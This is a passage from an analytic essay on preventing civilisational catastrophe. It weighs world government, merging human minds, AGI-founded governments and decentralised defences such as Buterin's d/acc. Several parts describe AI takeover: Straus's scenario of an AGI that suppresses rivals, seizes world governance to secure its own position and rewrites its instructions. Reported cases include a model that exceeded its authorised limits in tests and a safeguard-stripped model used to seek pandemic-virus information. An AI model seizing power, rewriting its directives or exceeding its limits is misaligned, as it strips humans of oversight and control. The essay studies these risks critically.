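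Crawford (2019), a planetary scientist, wants a federal world government that follows the principle of subsidiarity, under which a central authority does only what more local bodies can't do effectively. States would presumably still run their own schools and hospitals, while the world government dealt with planetary problems such as climate change and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In *Widening Perspectives*, Crawford also thinks a federation would be better at preserving cultural differences.

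Subsidiarity suits the control of nuclear weapons because no state can manage it alone. It offers less protection from central power when the danger is an engineered pathogen. If one careless country could allow billions of people to die, local governments can't police individuals reliably enough, and subsidiarity would then require a world government to do that policing, or at least supervise it.

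Crawford doubts that anybody could establish such a government yet. He agrees with Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, who wrote in 1948 that a world community must come before a world state, as an American people had come before the United States. Crawford hopes that "big history" and space exploration will help to create that community. Big history teaches the history of the universe, life and humanity as a single story that people of every nation share, and space exploration provides pictures of the whole Earth, which show no borders. He says he knows of no study that has tested whether such teaching changes people's outlook, and he suggests comparing groups of students before and after a course.

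A common identity of this kind would probably take generations to form, if it formed at all. Bostrom's argument about timing implies that there would not be enough time for this if a black ball came early. He mentions a quicker route, in which a superpower imposes its will on everyone else, but this would create a world government without the common identity. That is a concern because, according to Deudney, whom Crawford quotes on Morgenthau's position, people need a shared identity both to make a world state possible and to keep it from threatening them.

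## The case for merging minds, and plans that join it to a world government

A world government could watch people and settle disputes between states, but it would not change what anyone wants. Someone who wanted to kill everybody in a city would still want to, and the police would have to stop every attempt. Merging human minds would remove that desire. If everyone shared the same aims and made decisions together, nobody would build a weapon in secret, and no country would race another to build one first.

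Bostrom does not propose merging minds, but his argument leaves room for it. He thinks that changing people's motives "would at best offer only very partial protection" unless someone re-engineered human nature across the whole world, and joining everyone's minds would surely count as that. A merger would also reduce the number of independent actors, which Bostrom treats separately, as a form of coordination.

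### How many people would have to join

Nobody knows how destructive a future invention might be, so nobody knows how many people would have to misuse it to devastate civilisation. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude of destructiveness as roughly equally likely. If an invention lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, the limit is about as likely to be ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. He concludes that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such inventions by only 5 or 10 per cent.

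A simplified calculation shows why. It is an illustration of his reasoning, not an estimate of the real danger. Suppose that an easily misused invention has already appeared, and that the number of destroyers needed for devastation is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 1 to 8 billion, roughly the world's population. If N people want to destroy civilisation and all of them try, the risk is the probability that N is enough:

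risk = log N ÷ log 8,000,000,000

| Would-be destroyers left (N) | Share of the original 8,000 who have changed | Risk of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (one person in a million) | None | 39% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 36% |
| 80 | 99% | 19% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 9% |

Halving the number of destroyers from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, which is about 8 per cent of the original risk and so within Bostrom's range. Each further halving lowers it by another 3 points. To cut the risk in half, someone would have to change the minds of all but about 89 of the 8,000.

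The formula understates the risk under this approach in one respect, because it gives a risk of zero when a single destroyer remains, although one might be enough to cause devastation. Bostrom's five levels of destructiveness give a bleaker result if each is equally likely and devastation means 1.2 billion deaths. If an invention let each user kill a million people, it would take 1,200 destroyers to reach that total. At the four higher levels it would take 120, 12, 2 and 1. Both 8,000 and 4,000 remaining destroyers would be enough in all five cases, so halving the number from 8,000 would not reduce the risk. Eighty would be enough in three cases out of five, and one would be enough in one case out of five.

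A merger would lower these risks only if the would-be destroyers took part. If they joined at the same rate as everybody else, merging 99 per cent of humanity would leave 80 of them outside, and the risk in the table would be 19 per cent. They would probably be among the last to join, because someone planning a massacre has a reason not to share his thoughts. If all 8,000 refused, merging everyone else would leave the risk at 39 per cent.

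Merging minds therefore protects against this kind of danger only if nearly everyone joins. Since some people will refuse, someone has to force them to join or police them while they stay outside. Either task requires an authority with worldwide reach, so a merged mind would have to become a world government or rely on one.

A partial merger could still make policing cheaper. If 99 per cent of people merged, watching the remaining 80 million would cost about 11 billion dollars a year at the price Bostrom assumes for his surveillance system, compared with more than a trillion for watching everybody. This saving depends on the merged people being so reliably harmless that nobody needs to watch them. Bostrom also notes that making many people slightly more benevolent could help indirectly, since it might make society cooperative enough to support stronger governance.

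Preventing other dangers would require fewer people to merge. A nuclear first strike depends on only a few governments. But merging the minds of two presidents probably wouldn't be enough to prevent a strike, because their generals might well remove a president who had joined his mind to the enemy's.

The numbers are also more favourable to merging when the danger comes from ordinary selfishness. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small part of his income but devastates civilisation if half the world's people do it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt that many. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving lay between the two figures. A merged mind of slightly more than half of humanity could prevent the disaster by itself, because it would make a single decision and would suffer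 most of the harm if it chose badly.

The smallest merger that might help against a deliberate killer would include only people with access to a dangerous technology. Bostrom points out that a new biological weapon might at first require specialists and a particular type of laboratory, and that screening the staff could reduce the risk for several years. Merging the staff would be a very thorough kind of screening, but it would stop working once amateurs could make the weapon at home.

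### Why people might want to merge

Unless somebody uses force, a nearly universal merger requires nearly everyone to want it. Danaher and Petersen give the fullest account of why people might. They argue that living in a hivemind could be good, but they don't claim that it would be safe or protect against catastrophe. They ask readers to imagine that a polite version of the Borg arrives tomorrow and offers each person on Earth the choice of joining.

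Their first argument is only that the offer should be taken seriously. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have approved of slavery, colonialism, legal torture and denying women the legal rights of men. Very few people openly defend these views now. If moral beliefs can change so much, people today should accept that some of their own may be wrong, including the belief that individuals matter most.

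The philosopher Tim Christie has objected that the morality of a Borg-like society would differ so much from human morality that it is hard to imagine. Danaher and Petersen reply that people could get there gradually. Parents already text each other about who will collect a sick child. An implant might later let a woman silently tell her husband that she needs to get out of a party, and a better one might let a grandmother watch through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps. People could judge each step by the values they already hold. Danaher and Petersen also consider individualism fairly recent and local. The early Greeks gave priority to the family and the state, and many Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self.

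The history of moral change is a reason to keep an open mind, but an odd argument for moving away from individualism. Almost all the changes that Danaher and Petersen list gave individuals more protection, from slave owners, torturers or unequal laws. If that trend continued, people would value individuals more. A series of attractive steps can also lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen, which is what Assadi fears from competition.

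They set a reasonable standard for the stronger claim that merging is desirable. A hivemind would only need to provide some real goods and make up for the important losses, without preserving everything that people value now. A devoted parent may give up some success at work, but people don't conclude from this that having children is undesirable. They discuss four possible benefits of merging.

**Intimacy.** Friends and lovers try to know each other completely, but they can never directly share each other's feelings. Shared experience would remove that barrier. An obvious objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen answer that members of a looser hivemind could keep some sense of being separate, and that even a complete merger would only take the desire for closeness to its logical conclusion. The first answer is better, because people who want to understand a partner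 usually want that partner to remain a separate person.

**Solving problems.** People rely on knowledge that groups have built up. An untrained human alone in the wild would die sooner than a chimpanzee, and modern scientific papers often have so many specialised authors that none of them understands the whole paper. Danaher and Petersen think people will need to cooperate even more closely, because research now produces less for the same effort. They reject the objection that an achievement has value only if individuals accomplish it, replying that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. A merged mind that was much better at research would find defences against dangerous technologies sooner, but it would also sooner discover the civilisation-destroying technologies that Bostrom calls black balls.

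The argument that merging minds would make people more impartial comes closest to an argument for safety. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that the separate, lasting self is largely an illusion, and said he then felt less imprisoned in himself. Some Buddhists similarly blame attachment to the self for greed, pride and jealousy. If people stopped distinguishing themselves from others, they would have no reason to put themselves first. Danaher and Petersen make this argument cautiously, since they think individualism also encourages responsibility, courage and charity.

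But impartiality among the members of a merged mind would not protect outsiders, because the hivemind could be as selfish towards them as a nation often is towards foreigners. Parfit also changed his outlook by thinking about philosophy, without merging with anyone. If argument can change a few people's outlook in this way, it is a much less drastic method than merging, although it would be unlikely to persuade the apocalyptic residual.

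**Meaning.** Most secular philosophers think that a meaningful life involves personal fulfilment, doing something of objective value, or both. Danaher and Petersen follow the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan in arguing that none of this requires a single, separate person. A collective could feel fulfilled or discover the truth. Merging might even suit some theories better, such as Robert Nozick's view that meaning comes from going beyond one's own limits. It might also offer a longer life, much as a company can outlive its founders, though it is unclear whether the person would survive in a way he cares about.

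### The objections and what they mean for safety

Danaher and Petersen consider three objections to their case. The first is that people can't simply give up individualism. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a person, having one body and conflicting desires, must settle on one plan of action and think of himself as a single agent to act at all. Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike the bees in a hive.

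They offer four replies:

- People already contribute to cultures and institutions whose overall results no individual fully understands, which makes them more like bees than Christie allows.
- Some people have a weak sense of self. The philosopher Galen Strawson reports that he experiences his life as a series of short-lived selves.
- Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on present technology and might fail if people could join bodies or minds.
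- A merged mind could count as one large individual, which would inherit much of what people value about being individuals.

The third reply is the most important, because it turns the objection into a question about what technology can do. Strawson's example is less relevant, because he describes a weak connection between himself now and himself years ago, not a weak boundary between himself and other people. Someone could feel that way and still have plans that nobody else shared.

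The second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes put the group above the individual, and millions of people died. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes were not trying to create a group mind. Communists wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal, while nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. The readiness to sacrifice people often came from a belief that utopia was worth a few deaths. A hivemind need not involve that belief, because it would be one of several good ways to live. They also suggest that earlier attempts at unity may have failed because they lacked the necessary technology.

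This reply works for people who merge because they like the idea, but much less well for those who want to merge humanity to save it. If survival depends on everyone joining, a person who refuses is putting billions of lives at risk, and sacrificing him may look like a small loss by comparison. The safety argument would therefore bring back the attitude that Danaher and Petersen blame for much of the suffering under earlier regimes.

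The third objection Danaher and Petersen answer concerns consent. Some critics might say consent has no place in a hivemind, where individuals no longer matter. Others might say nobody can validly agree to join one, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that most people considering the choice still live in a society that values consent, so that value should apply at least until the transition is well advanced. They reject the comparison with slavery because a slave loses his freedom but still has a sense of himself as an individual. Members of a loose hivemind could be free to leave. Dissolving completely into a hivemind would be more like voluntary euthanasia, which many people think a person can rationally choose. They recommend trying moderate forms before doing anything irreversible.

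These conditions are sensible, but they would weaken a merger as a defence. A right to refuse would leave some dangerous people outside. A right to leave would let a member learn what the others knew about weapons and then go back to having a private mind. But without that right, members could not undo the merger if it went wrong.

### Czarnecki's federation and its enhanced council

The few plans that connect a world government with some kind of merging use the merging in different ways. Tony Czarnecki, an economist and futurist in London, has developed his plan over several books, including *Who could save Humanity from Superintelligence?* and *Democracy for Human Federation*. He fears that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than all humans, could wipe out humanity through malice or faulty design. He also worries about global warming, biotechnology and nuclear war, according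 to Federal Trust's *Preparing Humanity for coexistence with Superintelligence* (2019), which summarises his lecture on *Democracy for Human Federation*.

He wants to create a Human Federation, based on a reformed democracy, to unite people during the most dangerous decades. People would also build a superintelligence that inherited humanity's "Universal Values" and democratic principles, so that it became a friend. He thinks the reforms must happen by about 2030, while humans may still be able to control the AI, which leaves no time to set up a new world organisation. So he compared ten existing bodies and chose the European Union, which would first become a European Federation and then grow into the Human Federation.

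Czarnecki's later work also covers transhumans, people whose abilities technology has raised beyond the normal human range. In January 2023, he discussed a paper called "How Might Transhumans Control Superintelligence?" on episode 134 of the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*. He still expected a "tipping point" in 2030. He also talked about *Becoming a Butterfly*, a book in his Posthumans series, and about economic structures for Europe and the world that could keep up with technological change.

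In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) describes how these people would govern. The most fully enhanced humans would form a council and vote on a common decision for humanity. They would need to be quick and intelligent enough for the superintelligence to respect their decisions. Straus, who writes about world federalism, thinks this arrangement would best protect unenhanced people in a world dominated by an AI. But he regards the council as an aristocracy, whereas Czarnecki presents it as a democracy.

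The council is meant to give humanity representatives whom a superintelligence would take seriously. Its members would merge with machines, not with one another, and they would vote because they could still disagree. The plan therefore does nothing to remove differing motives.

Czarnecki would first reform democracy, then enlarge a European federation into a worldwide one, and then bring up a superintelligence to share its values. It is unclear how the first stages would bind the rest of the world. A European federation would have no authority over AI companies in America or China, and the European Union has not become a federation, though 2030 is only a few years away. It is also hard to see why implants would earn the council much respect from a machine thousands of times more intelligent than all humans.

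### A government founded by a machine

Straus reverses the order. He thinks advocates of world government have failed for over a century, while dangerous technologies have kept multiplying. People quickly adopt inventions for their benefits and notice the side effects later. This delay has shortened, but inventions also arrive faster now. His examples of future dangers include self-replicating nanomachines and "mirror life", organisms made from mirror images of normal biological molecules.

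He therefore expects AI to found the government that humans could not. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could match human thinking across all subjects and might then improve itself very rapidly. The first one would probably get far ahead and stop rivals from emerging. It would set up a world government to stabilize the world and secure its own position. Straus calls relying on AI a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, and accepts that AI might destroy humanity.

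Straus's account of how the AGI would keep order builds on an old idea about government. Medieval kings often had to fight wars against powerful nobles to enforce their will, whereas a modern state can arrest one lawbreaker and leave everybody else alone. World federalists wanted to extend this kind of enforcement to the whole planet. Straus thinks new technologies have made the idea look outdated, because a catastrophe could begin with something much smaller than a person. An AGI might make it workable again by watching both individuals and tiny changes in materials. If it could stop each threat that precisely, it might leave people free to run most of their own affairs. It might also become a worse totalitarian state than any in history, and he allows that both could be true.

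The AGI would make the decisions in his preferred version. Humans would have ways to advise it, and some would use implants to become intelligent enough for it to value their advice. Others would refuse them and remain "all natural". He calls this arrangement federalism because equal voting between such different beings seems absurd to him. The AI might also link itself to parts of human sentience and develop something like human feelings.

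As in Czarnecki's plan, nobody has to merge with another human. Straus gives two reasons for keeping minds separate. He thinks that an AGI would still face unanswered questions, such as what is good in itself, and would benefit from discussing them with beings whose experience differed from its own. He also cites Andreas Olsson's suggestion that a variety of voices would help the AGI notice and correct its mistakes; a fully merged humanity would provide only one human voice.

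The plan depends on whether the AGI would find such arguments persuasive. Straus expects it to rewrite whatever instructions humans give it, so he wants to influence it through continuing discussion. He asks how any argument could remain convincing after the AGI had reprogrammed itself, but he has no answer. He is also too confident about timing. He says that AGI is either impossible or inevitable, and that if it is possible, it will come soon. But AGI could be possible and still be centuries away.

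### Immortals who fear each other

An argument posted on an internet forum in 2026 comes much closer to using merged minds for safety. It begins with how death has limited people's power. People who grow old and fall ill need others to feed, protect and care for them, so they have reasons to cooperate. Even a dictator who conquered most of the world would eventually die, and his successors would probably divide or fight over what he left.

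Technology might remove both limits. If people no longer died of old age, a ruler could keep power indefinitely. If AI grew the food, cured diseases and did the research, he would no longer need other people. But they could still kill him, and he would have an endless future to lose. Each immortal might therefore try to control or eliminate the others, even without hating them, because they could become dangerous one day. The process would end with a singleton, which might be one person supported by AI.

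The proposed alternative is for people to merge their minds before anyone wins this struggle, by uploading their memories, values and personalities into a shared digital system. They could use human or robot bodies when they needed them, so someone might disconnect from a body in Europe and wake up in another on Mars. Because people would partly share their thoughts and intentions, they would no longer be complete strangers with hidden plans, and a quarrel between two of them would become more like one person's indecision.

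The fear behind the argument has some mathematical support. If the chance of a fatal attack were 1 per cent in every century, an immortal would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 50,000. Over an endless life, a fatal attack would become practically certain.

That result depends on the danger never fading. If the chance began at 1 per cent and halved every century, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent for ever. Immortals who had lived peacefully together for a thousand years might have reason to trust each other more. Anyone who attacked first would also risk losing his own endless future. And if technology could copy a mind, as the argument allows, people could keep copies in many places and would have much less to fear from a single murderer.

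Under the proposal, everyone would join the merged mind, which would make all the decisions. It leaves out who would build the shared system, who would control it while people were joining, and what would happen to those who refused. An immortal already close to absolute power would be the most important person to include, but he would have the least reason to upload himself. People would have to merge before he became strong enough to stop them, when the danger might still seem remote.

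Even according to the forum argument, successfully merging minds would still create a singleton, though a collective one, and a voluntary connection could gradually become irreversible. Nobody would rule over the others, but people might no longer exist as separate individuals.

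## The case for protection without a single authority

A world government or a fully merged humanity would put one decision-maker in charge of everyone. Other writers consider that dangerous in itself, because nobody would be left outside to notice or correct a mistake. They would divide the work of preventing catastrophe among many states, companies and laboratories. They would also build defences that work even if some people refuse to cooperate, and keep treaties for particular weapons and substances.

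No single author sets out this whole programme, and the contributors disagree about a good deal, including how far anyone should slow technology down.

### Ten teams or one

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the legal scholar Craig Lerner (2018) starts from the biblical story in which the survivors of the Flood build a tower to heaven and God stops them by confusing their language. Lerner thinks the resulting division was good for people. He also thinks the case for global governance rests on little more than the play on words that global threats must have global solutions.

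He argues that most threats don't affect everyone equally. Moderate warming could help farmers in Russia and Canada, and people in the Siberian city of Yakutsk, where the average January temperature is −38°C, may not see it as urgent. States will disagree even more about artificial intelligence, because some have much to gain from it. Most dangers that would kill everybody, such as a nearby supernova, are ones no government could prevent.

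His best argument is a piece of arithmetic. Engineers give vital systems independent backups. If three systems each fail one time in a hundred and any one of them is enough, all three will fail together only one time in a million. Research can work the same way. If ten teams work separately on a problem and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

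Lerner thinks fifty people would do considerably better in ten teams than in one group, because members of an institution tend to repeat what their superiors already believe. In 1983 a CIA analyst wrote a memo listing the problems that later brought down the Soviet Union, but hardly anyone agreed with him.

The calculation assumes that the teams make different mistakes. The space shuttle *Challenger* had several seals on its rocket boosters, but freezing weather affected all of them in the same way. Lerner concludes that the teams should come from different cultures. Separate countries can provide such teams, but a global institution probably can't.

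But the same formula counts against Lerner's argument when applied to laboratory escapes. If ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, the chance that at least one does is also 65 per cent, and every extra laboratory raises it. Economists call the search for a cure a "best-shot" problem, because one success is enough, and containment a "weakest-link" problem, because one failure is enough. Lerner's argument is strong for the search but weak for containment, and he doesn't separate the two.

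He also concedes that in an apocalyptic health crisis, a decisive cure would most likely come from centralised government planning. This is surprising, because finding a cure is the task his arithmetic suits best. The planner could, however, be a single national government rather than a world government.

Lerner expects states to act more decisively than global bodies because their officials answer to somebody. NASA, which the US Congress funds and oversees, has done most of the work of finding asteroids that might hit the Earth. He doubts that many people would want a United Nations committee to divert an asteroid. A global body's officials would answer to nobody in particular until someone decided whose votes counted, and a mission to save humanity might make them overconfident.

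Lerner's model of accountability, the Manhattan Project, is a poor one. It was fast and mostly American, but most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. It also created the weapon that Russell and Einstein wanted a world authority to control. The Moon landing supports Lerner's argument better. In 1962 President Kennedy asked Americans to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union did, and national pride helped build support for funding an achievement that people everywhere admired. The same rivalry also led the two countries to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

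### What a world without rivals would lose

Lerner wants rivals because they try different solutions. The economist Robin Hanson is more concerned with what happens to an institution that never faces rivals. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes systems that keep improving, such as living nature as a whole and industries with many competing firms, from systems that tend to decay. The second group includes single organisms, old firms, empires, legal codes and large computer programs.

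Software shows how this happens. Each change to a program tends to link parts that used to be separate, which makes the next change harder. Programmers can tidy up the structure for a while, much as the emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified, but eventually they usually throw the program away and write a new one. An industry stays healthy because new firms replace old ones. If a world government decayed, there would be no other government to replace it.

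Hanson offers this as a question and asks whether a simple, modular design might prevent the decay. He also lists benefits of global governance, including fewer wars, wider trade and action against global warming. He later added a study which found that premodern states decayed with age. But those states had neighbours, so the study can't show how much faster a state without any would decay.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that people will try a world government fairly soon and that it will go badly. It would promise too much, and without a foreign enemy it would inspire little loyalty. It might collapse and leave people vowing never to try again, or it might survive even if it did harm, because no outsider could threaten it. He advises people who want a world government to work on better methods of governing before creating one.

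Hanson also worries about a competent world government. He invented "futarchy", a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself and please its residents. It might do both very well and suppress all rivals, while humanity lived comfortably but dwindled towards extinction.

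The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, shares Bostrom's concern that nobody could escape a bad world government by emigrating.

Hanson also provides some of the best evidence against relying on separate states. In *The World Forager Elite* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that regulators already copy one another, because a regulator who deviates from the consensus gets more blame if something goes wrong. He cites nuclear power, aviation and human cloning as examples. In early 2020, he says, influential people agreed on lockdowns and masks, most of the world's health authorities then changed their advice on the new coronavirus at almost the same time, and no one anywhere tried contrary ideas.

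He exaggerated the uniformity. Sweden avoided a lockdown that spring, and in 2021 Britain ran a trial that deliberately infected volunteers, one of the ideas he said everyone had rejected. But if he is even partly right, nearly two hundred governments may produce only a handful of real experiments. Protecting national sovereignty would then not be enough to get the variety Lerner wants.

### Fear as a road to one world state

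Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, argues that fear of catastrophe could bring about a global tyranny. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the biblical enemy whose rise marks the start of the end times. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls them surprisingly libertarian. According to Fortune (2026), he repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and has co-written two essays on the subject for the religious journal *First Things*.

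A reader can follow the political argument without sharing the theology. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel treats the Antichrist partly as a recurring type of person who wants to rule the world, and names Nero and perhaps Napoleon as examples. He thinks that today such a person would promise to stop scientists, though people in an earlier age might have pictured a mad scientist.

Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes Thiel's remark to the *New York Times* that "one-world governance" is the default political answer to existential risks. A would-be ruler could therefore gain power by constantly talking about such risks. According to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025), this ruler would offer "peace and safety", and Thiel called the idea a "speculative thesis".

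Thiel is right that frightened people may accept powers they would otherwise refuse, and Bostrom expects this too. But this doesn't establish whether any particular warning is true. An ambitious ruler could exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, and people would still need protection from the real one.

History also counts against the prediction that fear of catastrophe will lead to a world government. After Hiroshima the danger was obvious, and some of the world's most famous people called for a world government. But no great power gave up its army, and countries formed two armed alliances out of fear. Thiel could reply that modern surveillance would make a world state much easier to run, but this would be awkward for him because he co-founded Palantir. Fortune reported in 2025 that recent contracts had spread Palantir's systems across American federal agencies and raised concerns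 about political targeting.

### Defences that work without consent

If emergencies tend to concentrate power, it makes sense to look for protection that needs no emergency powers. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed such a programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on speeding up protective technologies than on slowing dangerous ones. His examples include cleaner indoor air, software that programmers can prove secure, and systems that let many people check a doubtful claim.

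Buterin has a political reason for favouring defence. Where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, small communities can remain independent, whereas people who are easy to attack need a powerful protector and have to accept its terms. Assadi also thinks easy defence is one of three conditions that could save humanity from a future that nobody chose.

In a follow-up essay of January 2025, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin considered what to do if advanced AI arrived before defences were ready. He would begin by making people legally liable for harm that their AI systems cause. If that seemed too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that stopped them from running unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. One approval would cover every machine,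 so the three bodies couldn't shut down some owners' machines and let others run.

Even a committed decentraliser ends up with a worldwide switch. It is far weaker than a government, because its operators could only stop all the chips or let them all run. But the countries where companies make and use the chips would have to require the switch and prevent cheating, which amounts to a demanding treaty.

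The programme also needs someone to pay for the defences. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes much of safety as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid, so markets supply too little of it. He thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause and asks whether an "AI danger tax" could cover future risks, as a carbon tax does.

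In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) explains that markets can protect people when a danger is immediate and obvious. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, customers stopped buying it and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safer in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. By contrast with the Comet's crashes, this damage took decades to understand, and no customer could solve the problem by choosing a different refrigerator.

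States solved the ozone problem with the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom mentions as a rare success. Nielsen points out that business helped. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the change, so it supported the treaty after some hesitation. Nielsen wonders whether every country would have ratified the treaty if Du Pont had fought it. The case suggests that a narrow treaty has its best chance when someone has already developed a replacement for what it bans.

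In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), Vicky Chuqiao Yang and Anders Sandberg argue that the outcome of many disasters depends on how well governments and scientists use information scattered among many people. They propose using research on what makes groups perform well to improve the way people think together, which could help against many dangers at once.

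This offers some of the benefits of a merged mind while keeping people separate, which can help keep their errors independent. If a hundred people's estimates are each typically wrong by 10 units and their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by only about 1, but if they all make the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it. A better-informed group may notice a plot sooner, but its members can still want different things, and one of them may be behind the plot.

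### An engineered pandemic

Defences look most promising against disease. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves transmission, masks halve what remains, and rapid testing halves it again, each case causes an average of only 0.375 new cases, and the outbreak dies out. These measures don't require finding the attacker or getting cooperation from the country where the attacker works.

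The same measures would not stop a pathogen as contagious as measles, which causes about fifteen new infections per case. Each case would still cause nearly two, so the epidemic would keep growing. A fourth measure that halved transmission would only just stop it. Poor countries might have none of these protections, and an attacker could choose a pathogen that spread widely before anyone fell ill.

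Lerner's approach of using separate teams has already worked for vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pfizer and BioNTech, Moderna, and AstraZeneca and Oxford all produced vaccines within about a year, while Merck and the University of Queensland abandoned theirs. No world authority had to guess in advance which would work. But a vaccine cannot help people who die before it is ready, and with a much deadlier virus, they might be most of the victims.

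Treaties are a weaker safeguard here. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after signing it. Inspectors might find a weapons factory, but they would have much more trouble finding a few people in a small laboratory, and computers may be making such people more capable. Nielsen describes an experiment in which researchers asked participants to use an AI model with its safeguards removed to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Some got nearly all the key information, though they could have found it elsewhere with more effort.

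Better collective intelligence could help doctors in different countries recognise an unusual outbreak sooner, but only if their governments let them share what they know.

### An AI arms race

Competition causes much of the harm in an AI arms race, because no company or state wants to be the only one that stops for safety tests. Ten independent teams are still useful for finding safety methods, but they also give each other reasons to hurry. Defences that make computers harder to break into can limit what the winner could do, but they don't remove the reason to race. Better shared forecasts might help competitors see that they are all in danger, although states in a first-strike crisis may know that already.

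A treaty on AI is more realistic than one on disease because it would involve fewer participants. A handful of states could agree to limit the largest AI systems and let inspectors count the chips and visit the data centres. This might not last, however. Nielsen notes that GPT-3 was unusually large and expensive in 2020, but within four years many freely available models were far better, and some cost relatively little to train. A limit that at first applied to only a few giant projects might later have to cover thousands of small ones.

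Lerner doubts that scientists will give up exciting and profitable experiments when no law forbids them. Yet he recommends voluntary guidelines for AI, modelled on those biologists drew up at Asilomar in 1975, and thinks researchers might accept them to avoid harsher regulation. That incentive depends on governments being ready to regulate.

AI companies showed both restraint and its limits in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic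 committed to bringing in evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company could achieve industry coordination or global cooperation alone.

OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI could reverse that decision at any time.

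On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

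The United States and China have agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement does not limit what either country may build.

The rules that bind companies come from individual governments and the European Union. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies across its member states, though an amendment in July postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Neither law restrains a government's own military programme.

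### When one refusal is enough

Advocates of a world government reply that a single refusal could make all this fail. In Lerner's summary of their argument, if 194 countries regulate a dangerous technology and one important country doesn't, their efforts may achieve little. Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual extends this to individuals, since one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

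A country that won't sign a treaty probably won't join a world government either. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, Somin argues that countries large enough to wreck an agreement by refusing to cut emissions would also be large enough to block the same policy in a democratic world government. Such a government would improve on a treaty only if it could overrule those countries, and they would have to be persuaded to grant it that power or have it imposed on them. Where a few major powers cause most of the danger, an agreement among them might be enough even if smaller states stayed out.

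That doesn't address the lone attacker. Defences can protect people from him, but perhaps not from every weapon he could use. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He accepts that some may be almost impossible to defend against. If someone found an easy way to create a large black hole on the Earth, the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. He considers that implausible, but finds it plausible that someone could one day build tiny self-replicating machines that nobody could stop.

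For this reason Nielsen doesn't rule out surveillance. He suggests looking for a "provably beneficial" kind, which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. Most surveillance agencies work with little outside oversight and no effective competition, so he sees much room for improvement. For example, several bodies with different motives might share the work so that none controlled the whole system. He has no finished design, and he suspects there are better solutions. Such a system would also have to monitor laboratories in any country that refused to take part.

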